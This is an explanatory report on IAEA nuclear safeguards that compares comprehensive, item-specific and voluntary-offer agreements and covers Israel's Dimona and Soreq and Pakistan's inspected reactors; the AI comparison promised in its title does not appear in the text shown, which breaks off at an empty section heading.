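# Unequal nuclear safeguards: India, Pakistan, Israel and the nuclear-weapon states, and whether AI oversight could copy the exemptions

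## IAEA safeguards and the three kinds of agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants around the world to check that nobody turns their uranium or plutonium into weapons. Its accounting, inspection and monitoring are called safeguards. The IAEA also uses them to check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which nearly all states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

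The IAEA has much more access in some countries than in others. In Japan, its safeguards cover all the nuclear material that the government declares in peaceful use. In Israel, they cover one research reactor. In the United States, which runs more power reactors than any other country, they cover one storage site. The same inspectorate works in all three countries with much the same equipment, but under different agreements, of which there are three kinds.

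### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards work more like a bank audit than a police search. The state first declares to the IAEA what plants it has, how they are laid out and how much nuclear material each one holds. Operators then keep records of all the material that arrives, leaves or stays. This can involve a lot of paperwork. *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026) counts 4,958 accounting reports filed that year by Japan's 2,177 registered users of controlled nuclear material. The regulator passed the required ones on to the IAEA. At the end of 2025, Japan's records showed about 213 tonnes of plutonium and 22,536 tonnes of enriched uranium.

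The arithmetic behind the books is simple. Take the stock in one part of a plant at the start of the year, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what the operator actually measures at the end:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should hold 1,050 kg. If the scales show 1,048 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, since measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the insides of pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether ordinary error can explain it. This is harder at bigger plants, because a one per cent uncertainty on eight tonnes of plutonium is 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

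Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An intact seal on a storage cask means that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. Sometimes they have to rely mainly on such equipment. At Fukushima Daiichi, inspectors cannot easily do their normal work in three reactors because of the 2011 accident, so cameras and radiation monitors run around the clock. The Nuclear Regulation Authority used this equipment, along with some extra checks devised for the site, to confirm for 2025 that no nuclear material had left undeclared.

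Inspectors then visit to compare the books with the reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for a laboratory to test. Japan's designated laboratory analysed 169 samples in 2025 and found no significant difference from the operators' figures. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field that year, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

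The IAEA uses all of this to reach a yearly finding for each state, called the safeguards conclusion, whose wording depends on the kind of agreement in force. Inspectors look for diversion, meaning the movement of safeguarded material from peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose.

### Why enriched uranium and separated plutonium matter most

Obtaining the right material is the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon, and only a few materials are suitable. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent. Above 20 per cent the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched, and weapon designers typically want around 90 per cent. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons, which is why civilian enrichment plants attract so much attention.

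Plutonium forms inside any reactor that burns uranium, but it comes out mixed into spent fuel so radioactive that nobody can handle it without heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant removes this main barrier by dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium. The IAEA's working figure for the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

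Tonnage alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. Of Japan's 213 tonnes of plutonium, 173 tonnes are in fuel at power reactors. Its enriched uranium contains 394 tonnes of uranium-235, which works out at an average enrichment below 2 per cent.

The IAEA accounts for this with a unit called the effective kilogram. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the agency's 1968 rulebook, INFCIRC/66, which defines the unit. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent therefore comes to 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, and two kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent come to 2 × 0.9², also about 1.6. A tonne of natural uranium counts for a tenth of one effective kilogram. These totals help to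 determine how often inspectors may visit a plant.

IAEA analysts now also take time into account. For a given state, they list the routes by which it could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take, with two years or less counting as "near term". The short routes, and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing, get the most verification, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). By mid-2025 the agency had applied a refined version of the method to 45 states, all with the fullest coverage available. It has put off deciding how to use the method where its coverage is partial. That order makes sense because analysts can map a country's routes to a bomb with some confidence only if the country has declared its whole nuclear industry.

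### Where the right to inspect comes from

The IAEA has no general power to inspect. Its authority starts with Article III.A.5 of its Statute, the agency's founding treaty, which provides for safeguards in three situations. The IAEA may apply safeguards to anything supplied by the agency or under its supervision, to a deal between states if the parties ask, and, "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy.

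The last of these clauses seemed absurd to most delegates when it was proposed. David Fischer, later an assistant director general of the IAEA, described its origin in the IAEA Bulletin (1997). In the 1950s, many governments, some of them newly independent, deeply mistrusted the idea of foreign inspectors in their most advanced industrial sites. They might tolerate inspection by friendly Americans in return for American technology, but they were warier of strangers from an international body. At the conference on the Statute in October 1956, the United States got the Thai delegation to propose that a member should be able to invite inspectors into its own plants. Fischer recalled that most of those present put this down to American naivety and doubted that it was worth writing rules to cover the cost: "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?"

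A great many states made this request because of the NPT. Article III.1 obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. A government can choose whether to join, but once it does, it must conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all of that material. The Thai clause became the legal basis for those agreements. The nuclear-weapon states have also let inspectors in under this clause, but their requests are voluntary because Article III.1 places no duty on them.

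Article IX.3 of the NPT reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan first tested one openly in 1998, while Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. None of these three states has joined the treaty. To do so, each would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, give up any nuclear weapons it has and open all its nuclear activities to inspection.

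They still need reactors, fuel and parts. Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce weapons-usable material, unless the material involved comes under safeguards. Because of the 1967 cut-off, India, Pakistan and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon states under this rule, regardless of whether they have nuclear weapons. Exporters long took the rule to require inspection only of what they sold and what it produced, so a buyer could accept inspectors at one reactor and keep them out of another.

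### The three agreements side by side

The narrowest kind of safeguards agreement, which covers specified material, plants and equipment, is also the oldest. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that all safeguards agreements were of this kind before the NPT. The IAEA's governing board approved the model for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1971, and Finland brought the first such agreement into force the next year. The table compares the three kinds as they now stand.

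| Agreement | Who has it | What it covers | Can the state take items out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Not at will. Coverage ends when material is used up, diluted beyond use or exported; there is a narrow exception for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors |
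| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, plants and equipment that the agreement names | Only on the agreement's terms, for example by putting equivalent material in its place |
| Voluntary offer agreement | The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China | Facilities that the IAEA selects from a list offered by the state | Yes, after notifying the IAEA |

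The submarine exception may soon matter in practice. The IAEA was still discussing the necessary arrangements with states that plan nuclear-powered naval vessels when the EU (2026) addressed its board in June 2026.

A state with any of these agreements can add an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. The standard text of 1997 includes short-notice entry to any building on a nuclear site and access to fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. The content of protocols varies greatly between kinds of state, because those with comprehensive agreements accept the whole standard text, while the others choose which parts to accept.

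The protocol exists because audits of declared nuclear material could miss secret plants. Fischer, in the same IAEA Bulletin article, mocked the "mufomania" that followed the 1971 model, an obsession with small quantities of material unaccounted for (MUF) at declared plants. He argued that a government that wanted a bomb was much more likely to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant than to divert small amounts of plutonium from an inspected one. The drafters of the model knew about this risk, but they regarded finding secret plants as a job for intelligence services. Inspectors kept to declared sites until the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War showed how much they could miss, even in a country with a comprehensive agreement.

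### How many states have each kind

During 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Comprehensive agreements covered 182 of them, item-specific agreements covered three, and voluntary offer agreements covered five. Of the states with comprehensive agreements, 137 also had an additional protocol in force.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's summary of the Safeguards Statement for 2025, which the IAEA issued in June 2026, again gives 190 states: 182 with comprehensive agreements, three with item-specific agreements and five with voluntary offer agreements. The IAEA also applies safeguards in Taiwan, which it lists separately from its count of states. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol had risen to 138. Since then Guinea and Somalia have brought both instruments into force. These additions fit two other figures from 2026. *Statement by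 Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2026), delivered for Japan in June, welcomed the total of 140 states with both instruments. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), a July article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, gave a total of 192 states.

Counting states makes safeguards coverage look more even than it is. The eight states with partial agreements include every country known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons, except North Korea. A voluntary offer can also cover very little. In 2024 the five nuclear-weapon states had a total of ten facilities selected for safeguards, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *IAEA Safeguards Statement for 2024*. That year the IAEA did field work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide.

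At the end of 2025, three states had no safeguards agreement in force, even though the NPT obliged them to conclude one. According to the list in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, they were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. The agreements with Guinea and Somalia have since entered into force. The IAEA has no basis for inspecting in Equatorial Guinea until its agreement does too.

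North Korea is absent from the yearly totals for a different reason. Inspectors have been unable to carry out any safeguards there since April 2009, although the IAEA still counts the country's comprehensive agreement as in force.

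## Item-specific agreements: how inspection attaches to a reactor or a shipment

Item-specific agreements follow rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1960s, when its main task was to check individual nuclear exports. If a country bought a reactor abroad, the seller's government wanted assurance that the buyer would not use it to make weapons. The first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The IAEA added large reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966, and plants that convert uranium or make fuel in 1968. The resulting document, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), is usually known as INFCIRC/66/Rev.2.

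INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, the IAEA document used for item-specific agreements, is a set of procedures, not a model agreement. Each agreement incorporates those procedures by reference (Rockwood, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, 2013). A rule binds a state only if the state's own agreement includes it, so two countries that bought similar reactors could have different obligations.

### How an item comes under safeguards

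The rules for item-specific agreements follow the IAEA's Statute, which lets the agency apply safeguards when it runs a nuclear project itself, when the parties to a supply deal request them, or when a state submits some of its own nuclear activities.

When a state submits its own items for inspection, a seller has usually insisted on it, even though this sounds like the most voluntary of these routes. Rockwood writes that most states requested such agreements to satisfy their suppliers. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) likewise reports that a state could submit a plant it had built alone, but that the submitted items were usually imports.

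When an import arrives, the state notifies the IAEA, which adds it to an inventory kept for that agreement. The inventory has three parts:

- The main part lists the supplied plants, equipment and material, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium that the state makes with them.
- The subsidiary part lists other plants for as long as they hold material from the main part.
- The inactive part lists material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards or on which it has suspended them.

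Inspectors' rights depend on this inventory. They cannot enter a plant that is not listed, even if it is next door to one that is.

### What the state promises

The state promises not to use the listed items "in such a way as to further any military purpose". For those items, this is stricter than the promise in a comprehensive agreement, which rules out only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. Item-specific agreements therefore have no exception for submarines. But the promise covers only the listed items, so the government can build a bomb in an unlisted plant without breaking the promise.

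For some years governments could argue about whether the wording of item-specific agreements allowed "peaceful" nuclear explosions. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, although the IAEA (1983) pointed out that India had used no safeguarded material in the device. In February 1975 the IAEA's Director General told the board that the promise in these agreements ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements explicitly include this ban.

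These agreements may cover every known plant in a country, but the country may later build plants that they don't cover. The IAEA's 1983 booklet counted seven countries with all known plants under inspection at the end of 1982, including Argentina. All except Viet Nam, which had joined the NPT, remained legally free to build uninspected plants. *The future of safeguards under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2*, a 1988 article by the former IAEA safeguards official Buechler, lists Argentina among five countries that had significant uninspected plants running or under construction by the end of 1986.

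### How safeguards follow the material

Inspecting an imported reactor would achieve little if the buyer could carry off the plutonium made in it. The rulebook therefore covers any nuclear material that a state produces, processes or uses in a listed plant, wherever the material came from, and any that it produces from listed material in other plants. Uranium mined at home comes under safeguards when it enters an imported reactor. Plutonium bred in imported fuel is also covered, even if the reactor is home-built, and so is each later generation of plutonium produced from it.

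Inspectors can also enter a plant that would otherwise be closed to them if it receives listed material. If a state sends safeguarded spent fuel to its own uninspected reprocessing plant, the state and the IAEA may agree to confine inspection to the storage area until the fuel moves into the rest of the plant. Inspectors then measure and sample the safeguarded material separately where possible. If the operator cannot keep it apart from other fuel, they follow everything processed in that campaign, the period between two wash-outs of the equipment. Afterwards the state and the IAEA choose which part of the output will stay under safeguards. Inspection ends when the plant no longer holds any safeguarded material. Similar rules apply to plants that convert uranium or make fuel.

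When an uninspected reactor burns only a little safeguarded fuel, safeguards cover only part of the plutonium it produces. How much they cover depends on the share of the reactor's fissile material, the isotopes that sustain the chain reaction, that is under safeguards. If the share is 30 per cent or more, safeguards cover all the new plutonium, but if it is 20 per cent, they cover only a fifth.

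### How material leaves safeguards

At a state's request, the IAEA will exempt from safeguards up to 1 kg of plutonium or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, plus 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These limits cover the whole country at any one time. For uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, the amount counted towards the 1 kg limit is the weight multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A state could therefore exempt 125 kg of reactor fuel at 4 per cent. Plutonium is also exempt if it forms in a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year.

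The IAEA may temporarily suspend safeguards while material is away for processing, testing or research, normally on no more than one effective kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. Larger amounts of plutonium can qualify if they are still in spent fuel on its way to reprocessing, but the state must then provide something like collateral. One option is to place under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent, whose uranium-235 weighs as much as the plutonium in the fuel. For 40 kg of plutonium, that is about 44 kg of highly enriched uranium. This arrangement can last six months at most.

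With the IAEA's agreement, a state may permanently remove material from safeguards by substituting other material of the same element. The replacement must contain at least as much fissile material, at a similar or higher concentration. The rulebook's one exception to the same-element rule is that plutonium may replace the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less.

Safeguards can also end without any replacement if the IAEA finds that the state has consumed the material, diluted it beyond use or made it practically impossible to recover. They can also end when the state returns the material to its original supplier. Domestic uranium that came under safeguards only because it passed through an imported reactor can be released once a reprocessing plant has removed the plutonium, which stays under safeguards.

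### An example with numbers

Suppose a state outside the NPT imports a power reactor and 60 tonnes of fuel under an agreement that includes all of these rules. The quantities are invented but realistic.

The reactor and its fuel both go on the main inventory. Each year the operator removes 50 spent fuel assemblies. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, a light-water reactor assembly holds at most about half of the 8 kg of plutonium that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The year's spent fuel therefore contains up to about 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 times that amount, and safeguards cover all of it. The rulebook limits routine visits to smaller reactors, but not where the stock, yearly throughput or possible yearly plutonium production exceeds 60 effective kilograms. Plutonium counts at its full weight, so inspectors have a right of access to this reactor at all times.

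The following year, the state loads 20 tonnes of fuel made from its own uranium. The plutonium produced from this fuel, another 200 kg, still comes under inspection because the reactor is on the list.

The state now sends ten spent assemblies, containing 40 kg of plutonium, to its own uninspected reprocessing plant. The operator processes them together with fuel containing another 60 kg from an uninspected reactor. Inspectors follow all 100 kg through the plant. If the plant loses 1 per cent, it produces 99 kg, of which 39.6 kg stays under safeguards. The other 59.4 kg, enough for seven more bombs, returns to the uninspected side of the programme, where the inspectors have no right to follow it.

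Next, the state asks to swap 8 kg of the safeguarded plutonium for plutonium from its uninspected stock. If the safeguarded plutonium is 70 per cent fissile, the 8 kg contains 5.6 kg of fissile isotopes. The state could offer 7 kg of plutonium at 80 per cent, which also contains 5.6 kg. It could not offer plutonium at 50 per cent in any quantity, because the concentration would be too low. If the IAEA accepts the 7 kg, the safeguarded stock falls from 39.6 kg to 38.6 kg, but its fissile content stays at 27.7 kg. The agreement and its ban on military use no longer cover the original 8 kg. But the state has no more fissile material available for weapons than before, because it placed an equal amount under safeguards.

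Finally, the state makes the 38.6 kg into fuel for a home-built reactor. This fuel supplies 20 per cent of the reactor's fissile material, and the reactor goes on the subsidiary inventory while it holds the fuel. If the reactor makes 50 kg of new plutonium, safeguards cover 20 per cent of it, or 10 kg. They would have covered all 50 kg if the safeguarded share of the fissile material had been 30 per cent.

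### Why the lists include equipment and heavy water

A comprehensive agreement mainly covers nuclear material, whereas item-specific agreements often list pumps, machinery and other goods that contain none. The IAEA's 1983 booklet mentions safeguards on heavy water, zirconium tubes and reactor-grade graphite.

Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. A country with its own uranium and a supply of heavy water can therefore make plutonium without an enrichment plant. If it moved imported heavy water to an uninspected reactor, it could make plutonium there without importing any nuclear material. Listing the heavy water in an item-specific agreement prevents the country from doing this outside safeguards.

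Buechler argued that this is the only reason to inspect such goods. When all of a country's nuclear material is under safeguards, any plutonium made with the heavy water is too, so the IAEA does not need to track the heavy water itself.

Some agreements also cover know-how, requiring the IAEA to keep lists of technical information that a supplier has handed over. If the buyer uses that information to build a copy of an imported plant, the copy can also be added to the inventory of safeguarded items. Proving that an engineer copied a design is much harder than counting fuel assemblies, so this part of the system depends heavily on what the state reports.

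### The 1973 rule on how long safeguards last

The 1968 rulebook set no minimum duration for an agreement. It called continued safeguards on plutonium "desirable", but allowed safeguards on material to end when an agreement expired. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan notes in *Termination of safeguards on indigenous reactors* (2008) that the 1971 agreement for India's Tarapur reactors was to last as long as the supply deal with the United States, which mentioned 30 years. Plutonium lasts far longer than that. If an agreement ran out, the state might be left with a working reactor and decades of spent fuel, all free of inspection.

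In August 1973 the Director General proposed a remedy in a memorandum to the board, GOV/1621. The IAEA restricted its circulation, but Fischer and Szasz (1985) reprinted it in *Safeguarding the Atom*, and Varadarajan (2008) put the text online in *Gov/1621*. The memorandum recommended that future agreements last for as long as the state actually used the supplied items, and that material already covered stay under safeguards after an agreement ended.

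Termination closes the inventory to new supplies. Everything already on it stays under safeguards until it qualifies for removal, for example because the state has used it up or it has become useless for nuclear purposes. Any plutonium a listed reactor makes after termination goes on the inventory too. The agreement stops operating only when the inventory is empty. The board accepted these principles in 1973, and they became the standard for later agreements.

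Item-specific agreements were designed for goods that one country supplies to another. It is less clear what happens to a home-built reactor that a state volunteers for inspection. Varadarajan argued that the state could withdraw such a reactor if the conditions of its offer, such as a promised supply of foreign fuel, no longer held. He relied on a sentence in the memorandum's annex under which conditions for removing plants "could be based on" the rules for nuclear material, which include expiry.

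This reading is strained. The annex then specifies that a state could remove items it had consumed or could no longer use, or that had become practically irrecoverable. It does not list expiry, and the memorandum was meant to stop expiry from freeing supplied goods. The memorandum does not mention home-built plants, so what happens to them depends on the wording of the state's own agreement.

### Buechler's criticisms in 1988

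Buechler reported that at the end of 1986 the IAEA was applying 41 item-specific agreements in ten states and Taiwan. They covered 72 of the 485 facilities under safeguards outside the nuclear-weapon states. Twenty-nine of those 72 facilities came under at least two agreements, and some came under four.

He found three main faults. The first was limited scope. Inspectors could not adequately assure the world that a country was not making nuclear explosives, because it could do so in uninspected plants. Partial coverage also made their work harder at the plants they inspected. If a country had an uninspected reprocessing plant, the IAEA had to guard more carefully against the removal of spent fuel from an inspected reactor. Simpler checks would have been enough if all the country's plants had been under safeguards.

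The rules were also out of date. They offered little guidance on seals, cameras or the detailed accounting that the IAEA had since developed. They had special procedures for reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel-making plants, but none for enrichment plants. Some agreements therefore gave inspectors a technical basis that was too weak for their work.

The third fault was that agreements could overlap. Buechler described uranium that came from one country, went through a fuel plant supplied by another and was used in a reactor from a third. That uranium could fall under three agreements, each with its own inventory, while domestically produced uranium in the same reactor might fall under only one. Inspectors could find the same material on several lists but have no single list of everything in the building.

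Buechler's preferred remedy was a comprehensive agreement, perhaps with a public commitment to keep all present and future nuclear activities under safeguards. A state could do this without joining the NPT, as Albania had recently done. A state unwilling to go that far could promise to put every nuclear import under inspection. It could also replace its old agreements with a single open-ended one, to which it could add plants over time. This would remove the overlaps but would not by itself bring uninspected plants under safeguards. The least ambitious option was to keep the old agreements and modernise the detailed arrangements beneath them.

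Argentina and Brazil later chose full coverage, through a joint comprehensive agreement that entered into force in 1994. India chose a single umbrella agreement, which kept its military plants outside inspection. Buechler's figures are out of date, but his point about scope still applies to the three countries with item-specific agreements today.

### Why new agreements of this kind are rare

Exporters accepted item-specific agreements as long as they read Article III.2 of the NPT as covering only their own goods and what those goods produced. After India's 1974 test, some governments began to ask for more. In 1978 the United States wrote into law a policy of exporting only to countries with all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Australia, Canada and several western European countries followed the same policy. Others did not, and the IAEA warned in its 1983 booklet that exporters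 competing for scarce orders might relax their conditions.

The remaining western European exporters adopted the stricter policy in the early 1990s. *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), an archive summary of a British diplomatic document from October 1991, lists the United Kingdom, France, Belgium and the Netherlands as having done so, with Italy about to follow. At the meeting it describes, Germany proposed adding the policy to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that coordinate their rules on nuclear trade. Australia supported the proposal.

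In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a policy under which all 27 participating countries, including Russia and the United States, would require comprehensive safeguards for significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). Under the terms in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), the buyer must already have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and this condition applies to plants, equipment, components, material and technology on the group's control list.

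The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 requirement for comprehensive safeguards removed the main reason for signing an item-specific agreement. A country that accepts comprehensive safeguards no longer needs one, and a country that refuses them can no longer use one to buy a reactor from most exporters. The policy made exceptions for existing contracts and for exports essential to the safe operation of an existing safeguarded plant. A state can also still volunteer its own plant for safeguards or buy from an exporter outside the group. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement.

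## Israel and Pakistan: inspected plants beside uninspected weapons programmes

Israel and Pakistan have the same kind of safeguards agreement, but the IAEA inspects far more in Pakistan. For 2024, Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy lists one research reactor under safeguards in Israel, and seven power reactors, two research reactors and a separate store in Pakistan. The difference arises because Pakistan imports its power reactors from China and has to accept inspectors at every one, while Israel has no nuclear power stations.

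Neither country has opened its weapons programme to inspectors. Neither has begun talks on an additional protocol.

### Soreq and Dimona

Israel's inspected reactor is at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. The United States supplied it under Atoms for Peace, its 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and it started up in 1960. American officials inspected it at first, then handed the job to the IAEA in the mid-1960s. The current agreement between Israel, the United States and the IAEA, INFCIRC/249, dates from 1975.

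Soreq produces only about 5 megawatts of heat. Its fuel is highly enriched uranium, which contains so little uranium-238 that hardly any plutonium forms in it. Inspectors therefore mainly have to guard the fuel itself.

The reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, is much better suited to making plutonium for bombs. France secretly agreed to build it in 1957 and did not insist on IAEA safeguards. It runs on natural uranium and heavy water, and makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. At its original power of about 25 megawatts, 250 days of full operation would yield between 5 and 6 kg a year, not far short of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Many outside analysts think that Israel later raised the power, which would have increased the yield. No IAEA inventory lists the reactor, its fuel or the plant that separates its plutonium.

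### The American visits to Dimona

The United States tried to fill this gap itself. American intelligence identified the reactor in 1960, and that December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that it was for peaceful research. The historian Avner Cohen reconstructed what followed in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998).

In May 1961 two scientists from the US Atomic Energy Commission toured Dimona and found nothing that contradicted Ben-Gurion's account. The second visit, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. Two American scientists had come to inspect Soreq, and their hosts took them to Dimona on the way back from a trip to the Dead Sea.

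In the summer of 1963 President Kennedy wrote to Ben-Gurion and then to his successor, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could suffer if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. He asked for visits twice a year, with access to every part of the site and enough time to examine it. Eshkol agreed to visits but not to that timetable. American teams visited about once a year from 1964 to 1969, normally for a single day and usually on a Saturday, when most of the staff were at home.

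None of the teams found a plant for separating plutonium. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and a detailed description of one, underground beneath an ordinary-looking building.

Better-trained visitors would probably not have changed the result. Unlike IAEA inspectors at a listed reactor, the Americans had no declared inventory to check, so they could not work out how much fuel had gone through the reactor or how much plutonium should have come out. They had no seals or cameras on the site between visits. Israel chose the date and the route, and could have refused the next visit. The 1969 team complained about these limits and would not guarantee there was no weapons work at Dimona.

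Washington also had reason not to press, because proof of a weapons programme would have forced a president to punish a friendly government or be seen to tolerate the bomb. By 1969 American officials believed that Israel either had nuclear weapons or could quickly assemble them. President Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir that September, and the visits stopped. The two governments reached an unpublished understanding that Israel would keep quiet about its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT.

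### The votes on Israel at the IAEA

Arab governments have since tried to press Israel through the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members. Their draft resolution, "Israeli nuclear capabilities", called on Israel to join the NPT and put all its nuclear plants under safeguards. The resolution would not have bound Israel even if it had passed every year.

The resolution on Israel passed in 2009 by four votes. The IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) shows that opponents nearly stopped it. Canada moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 53 votes to 45, and a Swedish request for a pause then failed on a 49–49 tie. After the resolution passed, Israel's delegate said his country would not cooperate with it in any way.

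| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Rejected |

The figures for 2009, 2010 and 2015 come from the official records, the 2013 count from NDTV, and the 2014 count from the Washington Examiner's *Arab resolution on Israel defeated at IAEA meeting* (2014). The Arab states did not submit a draft in 2011 or 2012. According to the IAEA's record, Russia's delegate explained in 2013 that they had held back to avoid endangering preparations for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They tried again because the conference's organisers had postponed it without setting a new date.

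Support stayed within a narrow range, while opposition grew by 16 votes. In 2015 New Zealand voted against the text even though it supported much of its substance, mainly because the sponsors had circulated changes too late. It said it would seriously consider changing its vote the following year. Brazil and Thailand abstained in 2015, though they agreed that Israel should accept full safeguards or that much of the draft was sound, according to the IAEA's record.

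The main dispute was over naming one country. Israel objected that it had broken no treaty, since it had never joined the NPT, and that India and Pakistan had not joined either but faced no such resolution. The Arab states replied that Israel had isolated itself, because every other state in the region had joined. Pakistan voted for the resolution in 2009, 2010 and 2015, and India abstained each time.

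On the day in 2010 when the conference rejected the draft on Israel, it voted 120 to 0, with six abstentions, for a resolution that named no country and called for safeguards throughout the Middle East (IAEA, 2010). Israel abstained. In September 2026 the conference adopted an Egyptian resolution on the same subject, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

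Neither kind of resolution has brought an Israeli plant under inspection. The 2009 resolution led the Director General to visit Israel and write a report, but the result disappointed the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. In 2010 it complained that the IAEA's staff could not even list the Israeli plants that a comprehensive agreement would cover. This is unsurprising, because a state normally provides that list in its own declaration, and Israel has never had to make one.

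### The conference on a Middle East zone

Egypt has promoted the idea of a regional zone at the United Nations since 1974, before these votes took place. In 1991 the General Conference asked the IAEA's Director General to prepare a model safeguards agreement for the region. The IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi is still looking for the common ground needed to draft the agreement.

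Members of the NPT agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. The UN General Assembly then set up a separate conference, which first met in November 2019 without Israel or the United States. It did not meet in 2020 but has met every year since 2021, and a working committee now meets between sessions. The sixth session was scheduled for 17 to 21 November 2025 and the seventh for November 2026, both in New York.

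The obstacle is that Israel wants mutual recognition and peaceful relations before arms control, whereas Egypt asks how any peace could be comprehensive while one country keeps nuclear weapons. Israel also points out that several governments in the region broke the NPT's rules while they were members. That is a fair point, as Iraq showed before 1991. But inspectors can at least compare a false declaration with what they find, and Israel has made no declaration about Dimona for them to check.

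### Pakistan's inspected reactors

Every reactor under safeguards in Pakistan came from abroad, and almost every purchase has its own agreement. The earliest dates from 1962.

| Plant | Supplier | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PARR-1 research reactor | United States | INFCIRC/34 (1962) |
| Karachi 1, closed in 2021 | Canada | INFCIRC/135 (1969) |
| PARR-2 research reactor | China | INFCIRC/393 (1991) |
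| Chashma 1 | China | INFCIRC/418 (1993) |
| Chashma 2 | China | INFCIRC/705 (2007) |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | China | INFCIRC/816 (2011) |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | China | INFCIRC/920 (2017) |
| Chashma 5, under construction | China | Approved by the IAEA's board in March 2026 |

Six of Pakistan's seven completed power reactors are running. The seventh, Karachi 1, no longer makes electricity, but closing a reactor does not end safeguards on it or on its spent fuel.

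Uninspected plants can also weaken checks at an inspected one, as happened at Karachi 1. Canada stopped supplying the reactor's fuel in 1976, and Pakistan began to make its own in a plant that inspectors could not enter, so they had no independent count of the fuel bundles going to the reactor. Operators can refuel this type of reactor while it is running, so they could in principle have put unrecorded bundles through it and removed them. In 1981 the IAEA's Director General told the board that inspectors could no longer be confident of detecting diversion there. Pakistan later accepted more surveillance equipment.

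### The plants outside inspection

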